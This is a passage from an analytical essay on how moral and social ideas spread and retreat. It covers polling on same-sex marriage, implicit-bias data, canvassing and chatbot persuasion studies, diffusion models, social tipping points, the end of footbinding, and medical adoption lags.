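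Court rulings could work differently, by showing people what others now consider acceptable. Acceptance of same-sex relations was already rising in the early 1990s, about a decade before Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage, so legalisation cannot have started the change, though it may have sped it up. Acceptance rose by 9 points between 2014 and 2018, a period that includes the *Obergefell* ruling. That is about 2.3 points a year, modestly faster than the average of 1.9 since 2004.

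More direct evidence suggests that the ruling affected people's own views less than what they thought other people believed. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck questioned Americans repeatedly before and after *Obergefell*. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans had become more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change noticeably. Legalisation can also provoke resistance. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research in which hostility to gay people increased after the ruling in some states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves.

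Party leaders seem to have followed public opinion as support for same-sex marriage grew. Barack Obama endorsed it in 2012, a year after Gallup first found majority support, and Religion Unplugged interprets his switch as a response to the polls. Among Republicans, support rose from 22 per cent in 2004 to 55 per cent in 2021, even though the party's national platform still opposed same-sex marriage. Leaders more plausibly influenced what happened next.

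### The retreat

By May 2026 support for same-sex marriage had fallen to 65 per cent. Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose support dropped to 37 per cent, while Democratic support stayed at 87. Republicans have lost 18 of the 33 points they had gained since 2004, based on the 2004 figure in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026). The share of Republicans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points in four years, to 35 per cent, about where Gallup found it between 2005 and 2014.

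One poll is weak evidence for when a reversal began. Gallup's 2026 poll interviewed 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 points (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026, *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*). The margin on a difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points, as large as the whole decline in support for same-sex marriage since 2022, and it is wider still for subgroups such as independents. Support among independents fell from 76 per cent in 2025 to 67 per cent in 2026, but a good deal of that drop is probably chance.

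PRRI, which interviewed more than 22,000 adults in 2025, also found a decline, from 69 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent, so the national fall is probably real. The sharp fall among Republicans is less certain. PRRI put Republican support at 49 per cent in 2025, 15 points higher than it had found in 2015, while Gallup put it at 41. The two organisations word the question differently. The set of people who call themselves Republicans also changes. If those who favour same-sex marriage start calling themselves independents, Republican support falls without anyone changing their view of marriage.

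Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against programmes meant to foster acceptance of gay people and other groups. The timing and the concentration among Republicans are consistent with voters taking cues from their leaders, but also with voters reacting to arguments about transgender people, whom they may associate with gay rights. Polls taken a year apart can't separate these causes.

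Opinion on abortion had already shown that adults can move back and forth. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds little difference between American generations but larger swings over time. Views became more conservative during the 1980s and more liberal in the 1990s, turned sharply conservative around 2000, and have gradually become more liberal since. Short panels like Kiley and Vaisey's could easily miss such shared swings.

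The decline in support for same-sex marriage has removed much of the protection that generational replacement might have given against further losses. In PRRI's polls, support among adults under 30 fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 67 per cent in 2025, while support among the oldest group rose by 20 points, narrowing the gap between them from 30 points to 6. At the example country's rate of turnover, replacement would now raise overall support by only about a tenth of a point a year, and a small net loss among existing adults would outweigh that gain.

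### The bias series and its missed forecast

Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their own attitudes to social groups, offers far more data than any poll. Visitors state their explicit preference on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means they like both groups equally. They also take the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast they sort words and images into categories. Someone who sorts faster when gay people are paired with bad things than with good things gets a score showing implicit bias against gay people. Psychologists dispute how much the score reveals about an individual, but averages over many people are more reliable.

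Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2022) analysed 7.1 million of these tests, taken between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias had fallen on all six subjects they followed: sexuality, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight. Implicit bias had fallen by 65 per cent for sexuality and 26 per cent for race. They projected the American trends forward and expected most of them to continue. Yates (2025) repeats the implicit bias figures in *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* and describes an international study that found self-reported bias about sexuality fell by 43 per cent across 33 other countries between 2009 and 2019.

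Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, added data from 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024. They found that implicit and explicit bias had both risen slightly on every subject, including attitudes to transgender people, which were measured with a newer test. Implicit bias about sexuality rose by 9 per cent, although it had been forecast to fall by 44 per cent. Explicit bias about sexuality, which had been forecast to disappear, rose by 10 per cent.

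Percentages make these rises look larger than they were. Explicit bias about sexuality began the period at 0.08 on a scale that runs to 3, so a 10 per cent rise is about a hundredth of a point. The 79 per cent rise in explicit racial bias was a move from −0.04 to −0.01, from a very slight average preference for Black people to almost none. Although the observed figures missed the central forecasts, on every subject the figures for at least 90 per cent of months stayed within the forecasts' 95 per cent range. The evidence that bias stopped falling is stronger than the evidence for a general surge in prejudice.

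Some groups moved much more. Explicit bias about sexuality rose from 0.82 to 1.11 among conservatives, while liberals moved slightly further in favour of gay people. Among the youngest respondents, who had led the earlier decline, it rose from −0.17 to −0.01, compared with a rise of about 0.02 among the older group. Bartle (2026) disputes claims of rising homophobia, arguing that the young are still the least biased group and that trends commonly level off after rapid change. Bartle is right about the young, but levelling off explains a plateau, not an 18-point fall among Gallup's Republicans.

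The figures for the young are hard to reconcile. Young conservatives' explicit bias rose by about a quarter of a point, while young liberals' fell by about an eighth. Liberals make up about half the full sample and conservatives about a fifth, and the researchers weighted the young to match. For bias among the young as a whole to have risen by 0.16, it would have had to rise by more than half a point among those in the political middle. That seems a lot, although PRRI did find that the decline in support for same-sex marriage among the under-30s came mainly from independents, whose support fell from 75 to 64 per cent. Another possible explanation is that the mix of young people visiting the site changed in ways that the weights missed.

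The main objection to the whole series is that the site's respondents are volunteers, two-thirds of them women and four-fifths college-educated. In response, Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the data so that every month has the same balance of gender, race, education, age and politics. They also found the same trends among first-time visitors, among people sent by a school or employer, and among those who came by word of mouth. Weighting makes 2024 comparable with 2007, but it doesn't make the sample representative of the country or correct for unrecorded differences, such as people's reasons for taking a test of prejudice.

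Representative polls support the main finding on sexuality: acceptance stopped rising in the early 2020s and then slipped, and it fell among the young relative to the old. The polls can't be used to check the implicit scores. The causes are also uncertain. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest a combination of the pandemic, economic insecurity, political hostility and online rhetoric, but acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. States that voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 had more anti-gay bias, but the bias did not grow faster there. Internet searches about "sexual grooming", a theme of anti-gay campaigns, did not consistently precede a rise in bias either.

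### Conversations on the doorstep

Experiments can test whether a deliberate attempt at persuasion has a lasting effect, which trends can't show. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a paper reporting that a short conversation with a gay canvasser had made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage for months, but it retracted the paper in 2015 after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in the data.

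Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment on a related subject, reported in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). They recruited Miami voters for a series of online surveys, then sent canvassers to their homes in what looked like an unrelated visit. The 501 voters who came to the door were randomly assigned to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted around ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Both groups had opened the door to a canvasser, so the experiment compared similar people.

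Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth, and the difference was still there three months later. Broockman and Kalla note that it exceeded the average improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had seen opposing arguments. Under the settled-dispositions model, such a shift should wear off, so these voters' baselines had apparently changed, at least for those three months.

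Later results were smaller. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters. In one, about unauthorised immigrants, arguments alone had no effect. Conversations that added a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories had an effect that lasted at least four months, but it was only 0.08 standard deviations. An effect of that size would shift an even split of opinion to roughly 53 to 47 among the people canvassed. Replacement in the example country takes almost five years to move opinion that far, but it reaches everyone, while canvassers reach only the voters they find at home.

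### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, which removes the main limit on canvassing. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. But the study tested beliefs about facts, and the results may be different for political or moral views.

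Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. A conversation typically shifted agreement with a political statement by around 9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained. Most of the shift had worn off, as one would expect from the settled-dispositions model.

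The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. Training or instructing a model to persuade tended to make its claims less accurate. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have surpassed them, so the effects could now be larger.

Elections look harder to influence. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were around 10 points in similar tests in Canada and Poland, where voters may have held weaker views of the candidates.

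All these participants had agreed to join a study and gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes. Outside an experiment, people can leave the conversation at any time, and those who most dislike a conclusion may never start one. Chatbots can also argue for either side. If rival campaigns used them equally well, many of the shifts would cancel out, and average opinion might hardly move even if many people changed their minds.

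## How ideas and norms spread from person to person

Canvassers and chatbots talk to people one at a time, but someone who finds an argument convincing may still wait to see what friends and neighbours think before acting on it. If enough people wait for each other, a society can keep a custom that few of its members would defend in private.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

The classic study of how a new idea spreads was about hybrid corn, which is bred by crossing inbred lines. The seed went on sale in the United States in the 1920s and usually gave bigger harvests than older varieties. *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (Ryan and Gross, 1943) traced when farmers heard of the seed, when they planted it and who influenced them. Gross interviewed farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

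Rogers reports that all but 2 of the 259 farmers in the study adopted the hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941. Ten per cent had adopted it by 1933 and 40 per cent by 1936. The average farmer adopted the seed about nine years after first hearing of it. Bohlen and Beal (1957), in *The Diffusion Process*, give about five years from first hearing of it to first trying it. The two figures are compatible if adoption means planting the whole farm with hybrids, since farmers typically spent another three or four years on small trial plots.

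Lack of information therefore explains only a small part of the delay. Most farmers first heard of the seed from a salesman, but they most often credited neighbours with persuading them. Bohlen and Beal found a similar pattern across 35 studies of farming and household practices. People usually first heard of a practice from newspapers, magazines or radio, then turned to neighbours and friends to judge whether it would work for them. They suspected the media and salesmen of just wanting to sell something.

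In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross described the spread of hybrid corn as extremely rapid compared with that of other scientifically approved practices. Yet some farmers started using the seed ten years or more after others, even though they could expect more corn from it and nobody had a moral objection to it.

How much the farmers copied each other is uncertain. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, examined 166 comparisons from Iowa field trials, and hybrids yielded at least 1 per cent more than older varieties in 164 of them. But farmers could not save hybrid seed for the next year, and Sutch argues that the economic advantage was still unclear in 1936. He attributes the early adoptions mainly to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading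 hybrid seed company. He attributes many of the later ones to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which showed how well one hybrid withstood dry weather. The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), attributed regional differences in adoption to differences in profit.

A campaign or a drought that affects a whole district can make neighbours adopt at about the same time without any of them copying the others. The same problem overturned the famous conclusion of *Medical Innovation* (1966), by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, that doctors in Illinois had started prescribing a new antibiotic because their colleagues influenced them. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien added data on drug advertising in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared. The Iowa farmers did at least name their neighbours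 as an influence, though they were recalling decisions made years earlier.

### What makes an idea easy to adopt

According to Rogers, how fast an innovation spreads depends partly on how the people considering it perceive five attributes. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what it would replace. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use, trialability is whether people can test it on a small scale, and observability is whether others can see the results. Rogers regards relative advantage and compatibility as especially important.

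Hybrid corn did well on most of these. A farmer could try it on a corner of one field, and the neighbours could see the crop. But it had one social drawback. According to Bohlen and Beal, farmers in many communities had gained status as good judges of seed corn, and they lost that status when everyone began buying seed from a company.

Moral ideas tend to do worse. The relative advantage of abolition went to enslaved people thousands of miles away, while a British family in 1787 could expect to pay more for sugar. The idea was compatible with much of Christian teaching but not with property law or the interests of the ports. It was simple enough to understand, but a family could hardly try it out on a small scale. The sugar boycotts of the 1790s partly solved this problem, because a household could give up slave-grown sugar for a month and its guests would notice. Rogers expects innovations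 that consist only of ideas to spread more slowly because other people can't see them. The benefit of antisepsis was also hard to see, since it was an infection that did not occur.

Rogers describes a failed campaign to get people in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, to boil their drinking water. In two years of home visits, a health worker persuaded eleven families. By local custom, only sick people drank boiled water. One of the women who boiled it considered herself ill, and another was a migrant from the highlands whom the village had never accepted, so she had no social standing to lose. Neither was someone the other women wanted to imitate. Early converts to an unpopular moral cause may have the same problem, because the people who risk least by defying a norm often have the least influence over everyone else.

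The five attributes are more useful for explaining the past than for forecasting, because after an idea has been widely accepted, it is easy to look back and conclude that it was compatible with people's values.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the adoption curve into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and tested it on sales of eleven kinds of household goods. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) the rate at which they are adopting at that moment. As *The Bass Model* explains, Bass assumed that the chance of adoption among those who have not yet adopted is

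f(t) ÷ (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

Here p stands for influences from outside the group, such as advertising or news, which work even when nobody has adopted yet. The imitation coefficient q measures the pull of those who already have. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, about 3 per cent of the remaining people adopt each year at first. Once half have adopted, imitation adds another 19 points to that yearly rate. Starting from F(0) = 0, the solution is

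F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^−(p+q)t)

When q is larger than p, this gives an S-shaped curve. New adoptions peak at t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q), shortly before half the group has adopted. Two illustrative cases show how much the timing can vary:

| Stage | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.001, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent have adopted | 2.3 years | 24.8 years |
| New adoptions peak | 6.2 years | 45.6 years |
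| 90 per cent have adopted | 11.8 years | 67.5 years |

The first case resembles a successful consumer product. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes, gives average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. The second case has much weaker imitation and isn't drawn from data. It illustrates what values would produce delays like the 46 years Britain took to abolish slavery or the 62 it took to let women vote on equal terms with men.

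After ten years, fewer than 2 per cent of people in the slow case have adopted the idea, so even a careful observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that it isn't spreading. Doubling p, for instance through more publicity, would bring the peak forward from about 46 years to 38. Doubling q, so that each convert had twice the influence on others, would bring it forward to 26, which suggests that effort would do most good if it went into increasing converts' influence.

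*Diffusion of New Products* reports that the Bass pattern recurs for many products in many countries. But a good fit is weak evidence of imitation, because q also captures anything else that increasingly encourages adoption, such as falling prices. Sutch notes that a contagion model is one of many that fit the data on hybrid corn. The Bass model also assumes that everyone in the group eventually adopts the idea and nobody gives it up, so it could not have produced the recent decline in support for same-sex marriage.

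### When one contact is not enough

In the Bass model, every adopter has the same influence on everyone else. Real people mostly hear from those they know, and for some ideas, hearing from one acquaintance is not enough. A person can catch a cold or learn news from a single contact. Joining a strike or dropping a family custom is risky, so most people would want to see several others do it first. Damon Centola and Michael Macy called spread that requires contact with several adopters "complex contagion" in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007).

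News and risky ideas spread best through different kinds of social networks. News travels fastest when some people have contacts far outside their own circle, because each such contact can carry it to a new group. A risky idea can fail to spread this way, because a person in the distant group knows only one person who has adopted it and has nobody nearby to confirm that it is sensible. In a tightly knit circle, where a person's friends are also friends with each other, several of them can confirm it.

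In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola tested whether behaviour spreads better through clustered networks or random ones. He placed 1,528 volunteers in anonymous online health communities and gave each a fixed set of "health buddies". In the clustered networks, which made up half of the total, a person's buddies were mostly connected with each other. In the rest, the connections were random. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies. Centola then started a health forum with one member in each network, and whenever someone joined, their buddies received an invitation. The forum spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks, where 54 per cent of people joined on average, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. People were more likely to join after a second invitation than after only one.

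In 2013 about three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement* (State and Adamic, 2015) found that many of them did so only after several friends had. Friends tend to share opinions, so part of this pattern would have appeared even if they had not influenced each other.

More recent theory has narrowed the claim that close-knit groups spread complex contagions faster. In *Long Ties Accelerate Noisy Threshold-Based Contagions* (2024), Dean Eckles and colleagues showed mathematically that distant contacts speed up complex contagion if people occasionally adopt an idea with less confirmation from others than they usually need. The advantage of close-knit groups probably depends on how strictly people require that confirmation. They may be very strict when holding a belief could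 mean losing their job or family.

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Mark Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can depend on one person. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if no one else is rioting. Another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

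Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends. A newspaper might call the first crowd a mob of radicals and the second a peaceful gathering with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds followed a bell curve, which is less contrived than even spacing. In a large crowd with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 points, action stops when about 4 per cent have joined. If the standard deviation is 13 points, nearly everyone joins, because the slightly wider spread includes just enough people with low thresholds to keep the process going. The two crowds are equally willing on average, so the failure of a protest or a reform is poor evidence of how many people sympathised with it.

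### Hidden opinions and wrong guesses

People can react only to the views that others reveal. Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes "preference falsification", in which people avoid trouble by publicly supporting something they privately reject. When many people do this, opposition looks weaker than it is, which gives everyone another reason to keep quiet. A small shock can then set off a cascade, in which each person who speaks out makes it easier for others to do the same. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of the people who brought it about. The theory is hard to test in advance because it applies where people hide the opinions researchers would need to measure.

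People who conceal their views may also come to change them. *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis* (Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron, 2024) simulates a population in which everyone has a private and a public opinion and sees only the public opinions of others. It adds a rule that people bring their private opinion into line with the group's only when they are already voicing the group's opinion. With this rule, which opinion held the majority came to depend on the population's history, and an old majority could survive conditions that would otherwise have ended it. The simulation is evidence that rationalising one's own public statements could delay social change, but it doesn't show that this has happened in any real society.

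Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. The landlords who misjudged each other's willingness to rent to unmarried couples came close to this. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found a stronger case in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups of about 30 and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent agreed, and about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

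The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, which changed what some of them did. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

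Similar misjudgments exist on a much larger scale. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Peter Andre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of others in their country would.

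People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, which makes them underestimate any large majority. This could explain part of the Saudi result, but not the average guess of 43 per cent in the climate survey, which is below 50. A more serious doubt about the climate survey is whether people would pay what they said they would. If many would not, the pessimistic guesses might match people's behaviour better than the survey answers do.

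Correcting a mistaken belief about others can also weaken a tolerant norm. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2020) reports another experiment, in which Americans became more willing to donate openly to an anti-immigrant organisation after learning that Donald Trump was very likely to win their state. The information made people more open about views they already held. When a society seems to have accepted a moral idea, many people may only have stopped objecting aloud, and they may start again once they learn how many others agree with them.

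### How footbinding ended

Families in China used to bind the feet of their young daughters, bending the toes under and wrapping the foot tightly for years to keep it small. The process was extremely painful and left women barely able to walk. By 1835, it affected between half and four-fifths of women, depending on the region. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) tried to explain why a practice that had lasted a thousand years mostly ended in a single generation.

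Earlier attempts to stop footbinding had failed. The Manchu rulers threatened severe penalties in 1665 and issued another edict in 1847. Influential scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century. Some of the parents who bound their daughters' feet also thought it useless, but they believed that no respectable family would accept a daughter-in-law with natural feet. Mackie describes footbinding as a convention, like driving on the left. Everyone might be better off with the alternative, but anyone who switched alone would suffer.

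In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it meant there would be men willing to marry the daughters. Chinese reformers adopted the method, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also explained the medical harm and pointed out that the rest of the world did not bind feet.

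Mackie uses a diagram to show how the pledge and the publicity worked together. Suppose a district has 100 families, and at least 30 would have to give up binding together to be as well off as before, because in a smaller group their children would have too few possible marriage partners. Suppose also that a family acting alone would gain by joining them only once 38 had already stopped. A group of 30 can then last if the public pledge keeps its members from defecting, but it won't attract the other families. If publicity persuades parents that natural feet are healthier, both numbers fall. Once the number needed to attract a family acting alone drops below 30, the other families gain by joining those who have already pledged, and the whole district gives up binding.

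Mackie's best figures come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be figures for successive groups of girls, since deformed feet did not recover. Footbinding ended for new groups of girls within about twenty years, far faster than adults' views could have changed through older generations dying and younger ones replacing them.

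The speed fits Mackie's theory, but it doesn't prove that the pledges caused the change. Even 300,000 members were less than a tenth of 1 per cent of China's roughly 400 million people. That could still have been enough in places where members clustered in one marriage market, but it is unlikely to have been enough everywhere. The new republic also banned footbinding in 1912, and by Mackie's account the ban worked in many places. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer an economic explanation, based on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women. They argue that binding kept girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that parents stopped binding when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work.

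Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end female genital cutting in parts of Africa, which he considered the same kind of convention. He later recounted learning in 1998 that villages in Senegal had already devised such a pledge without knowing of his theory, and that the idea was spreading between villages. A direct test gave the theory less support. In *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm*, Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues (2015) estimated how common the practice was in 45 communities in Sudan. If families had to match their neighbours, nearly all or nearly none of the families in each community should have cut their daughters. Instead, the rates varied widely, and families in the same community often differed. Families who marry outside their own village might not need to match their neighbours, but the result still suggests that many families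 decide for themselves, and that a pledge by a minority would not automatically lead the others to join.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how large a minority has to be to change a group's convention, which historical cases cannot show. They divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, participants met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and proposed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always proposed the same alternative name.

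When the confederates made up less than about 25 per cent of the group, the old name survived. At 25 per cent or more, most of the other participants switched. The researchers had predicted a tipping point near this size from a model in which people choose the name that would have worked best in their recent rounds. In that model, the minority has to be larger when people have longer memories, so the tipping point is not always 25 per cent.

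James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied a harder kind of change in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, where participants had a real stake in the outcome. Over many rounds, the payoffs shifted so that more and more participants would have preferred a new option, but anyone whose choice didn't match their partner's paid a penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon the old option. Many groups kept the old option long after switching would have benefited them. This happened even when participants could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Measures that gave everybody a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups to switch.

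Neither experiment involved moral conviction. Participants in the naming game had no moral reason to prefer one name for a face over another, and they gave up the old name as soon as it stopped paying. People with moral convictions behave differently. In *Opposing Torture*, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka (2012) put people who opposed torture into discussions in which everyone else appeared to support it. The more strongly participants saw their opposition as a moral matter, the less they gave in to the majority. Such conviction can give a campaign members who refuse to yield, like the confederates in the naming game. But it also makes the campaign's opponents harder to persuade, and the naming game had no opponents with moral convictions.

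Polls show no sign of a jump at 25 per cent either. American support for same-sex marriage was already past that level in 1996 and took another fifteen years to reach a majority, while approval of interracial marriage rose in a nearly straight line. Polls aren't a fair test of the experiments, since most people who tell a pollster they approve of something do nothing to promote it, but they do suggest a limit to what tipping points can explain. Customs such as footbinding can change abruptly because people who want to marry, trade or talk with others have to match what they do. But people can think slavery is wrong without their neighbours' agreement, so private opinions of that kind are less likely to change all at once.

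## The delay between evidence and adoption

The adoption lag of an idea is the time between good evidence for it and its general use. Factual ideas can take as long to adopt as moral ones, even though a trial can settle a factual question more cleanly than anything can settle a moral one. The Royal Navy took 48 years to adopt lemon juice after James Lind's trial of remedies for scurvy, about as long as the organised campaign against British slavery needed.

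A practical idea usually passes through four stages. Somebody finds the evidence, other experts accept it, an authority makes it policy, and large numbers of people change what they do. The table gives rough dates for six cases. The date of expert acceptance is the hardest to determine because experts rarely vote on whether to accept an idea.

| Case | Evidence | Most experts accept it | Official policy | General practice |
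|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 1846 | 1847 | None needed | 1853 |
| Antiseptic surgery | 1867 | About 1880 | None needed | 1890s |
| Citrus in the Royal Navy | 1747 | 1790s | 1795 | About 1800 |
| Smoking and lung cancer (US) | 1950 | Early 1960s | 1964 | Smoking rate halved by about 2004 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1965 | 1970s | 1973 | Late 1980s |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 | 1996 in rich countries |

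The delay comes at different stages in different cases. The navy took decades to accept that citrus prevented scurvy, then changed its practice within a few years. With smoking, most of the delay came after experts had agreed that it was harmful.

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

*Slow Ideas*, by the surgeon Atul Gawande (2013), compares two medical advances that reached the same hospitals at very different speeds. On 16 October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a young man having a tumour cut from his jaw, and the patient only muttered. A report appeared four weeks later. By mid-December surgeons in Paris and London were using ether, and by the following June it had reached most regions of the world. Some elderly surgeons insisted that pain was a necessary evil, but they soon began using ether too. Within seven years virtually every hospital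 in Britain and America had adopted anaesthesia.

Infection used to kill up to half the patients who had major operations. In 1867 Joseph Lister reported in *The Lancet* that cleaning hands, wounds and instruments with carbolic acid greatly reduced these deaths. Two decades later, a trainee at the hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether found surgeons still washing their hands carelessly and operating in coats stiff with old blood. Lister's recommendations took about a generation to become routine.

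Gawande gives two reasons why surgeons adopted anaesthesia faster than antisepsis. Anaesthesia stopped visible pain at once, while antisepsis acted against invisible germs that did their harm after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's own work easier, while carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. In Rogers's terms, ether was far more observable, and its relative advantage went to the surgeon who had to adopt it as well as to the patient. Gawande rejects several other explanations because they apply to both methods. Both could attract paying patients, antisepsis by lowering the death rate. Both seemed strange at first, and both were fiddly, since ether needed an inhaler that surgeons had to keep adjusting.

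With only two cases, it is hard to know which difference mattered most, and the evidence for ether was also stronger than the evidence for Lister's method. One patient who stayed silent during surgery was enough to show that ether worked. Lister had to rely on statistics. Before he introduced his method, 16 of his 35 amputation patients died, compared with 6 of 40 afterwards. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but hospital death rates also varied from year to year for other reasons. Some surgeons who rejected Lister's theory, such as Lawson Tait in Birmingham, got good results with soap and water, and Lister himself gave up his carbolic spray in 1890. Surgeons therefore spent part of the delay working out which parts of the method mattered.

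Better statistics did not always speed adoption. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the monthly death rate among mothers fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Most of his colleagues were unconvinced. He could not say what the washing removed, he published no full account until 1861, and anyone who agreed with him had to accept that doctors had been killing their patients.

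The last stage can remain unfinished for more than a century. When Gawande visited hospitals in northern India, only 4 per cent of birth attendants washed their hands properly for deliveries. He and his colleagues sent coaches to work alongside the staff. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau et al., 2017) reports that after two months, attendants with coaches completed about 73 per cent of the essential practices, compared with 42 per cent for those without. Four months after the coaching ended, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 62 and 44 per cent. Deaths and serious complications were no lower in the coached hospitals, so even a real change in practice may be too small, or address too few of the causes of death, to save lives.

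### Scurvy, learned and forgotten

On the East India Company's first voyage, in 1601, James Lancaster gave the men on his ship three spoonfuls of lemon juice each morning. By the time the fleet reached southern Africa, the crews of the other three ships were so weak from scurvy that Lancaster's men had to help them anchor. Nobody had planned a comparison, though later writers often describe this as an experiment. The company's surgeon John Woodall recommended lemon juice in a handbook of 1617, but for more than a century afterward it was only one of dozens of supposed cures.

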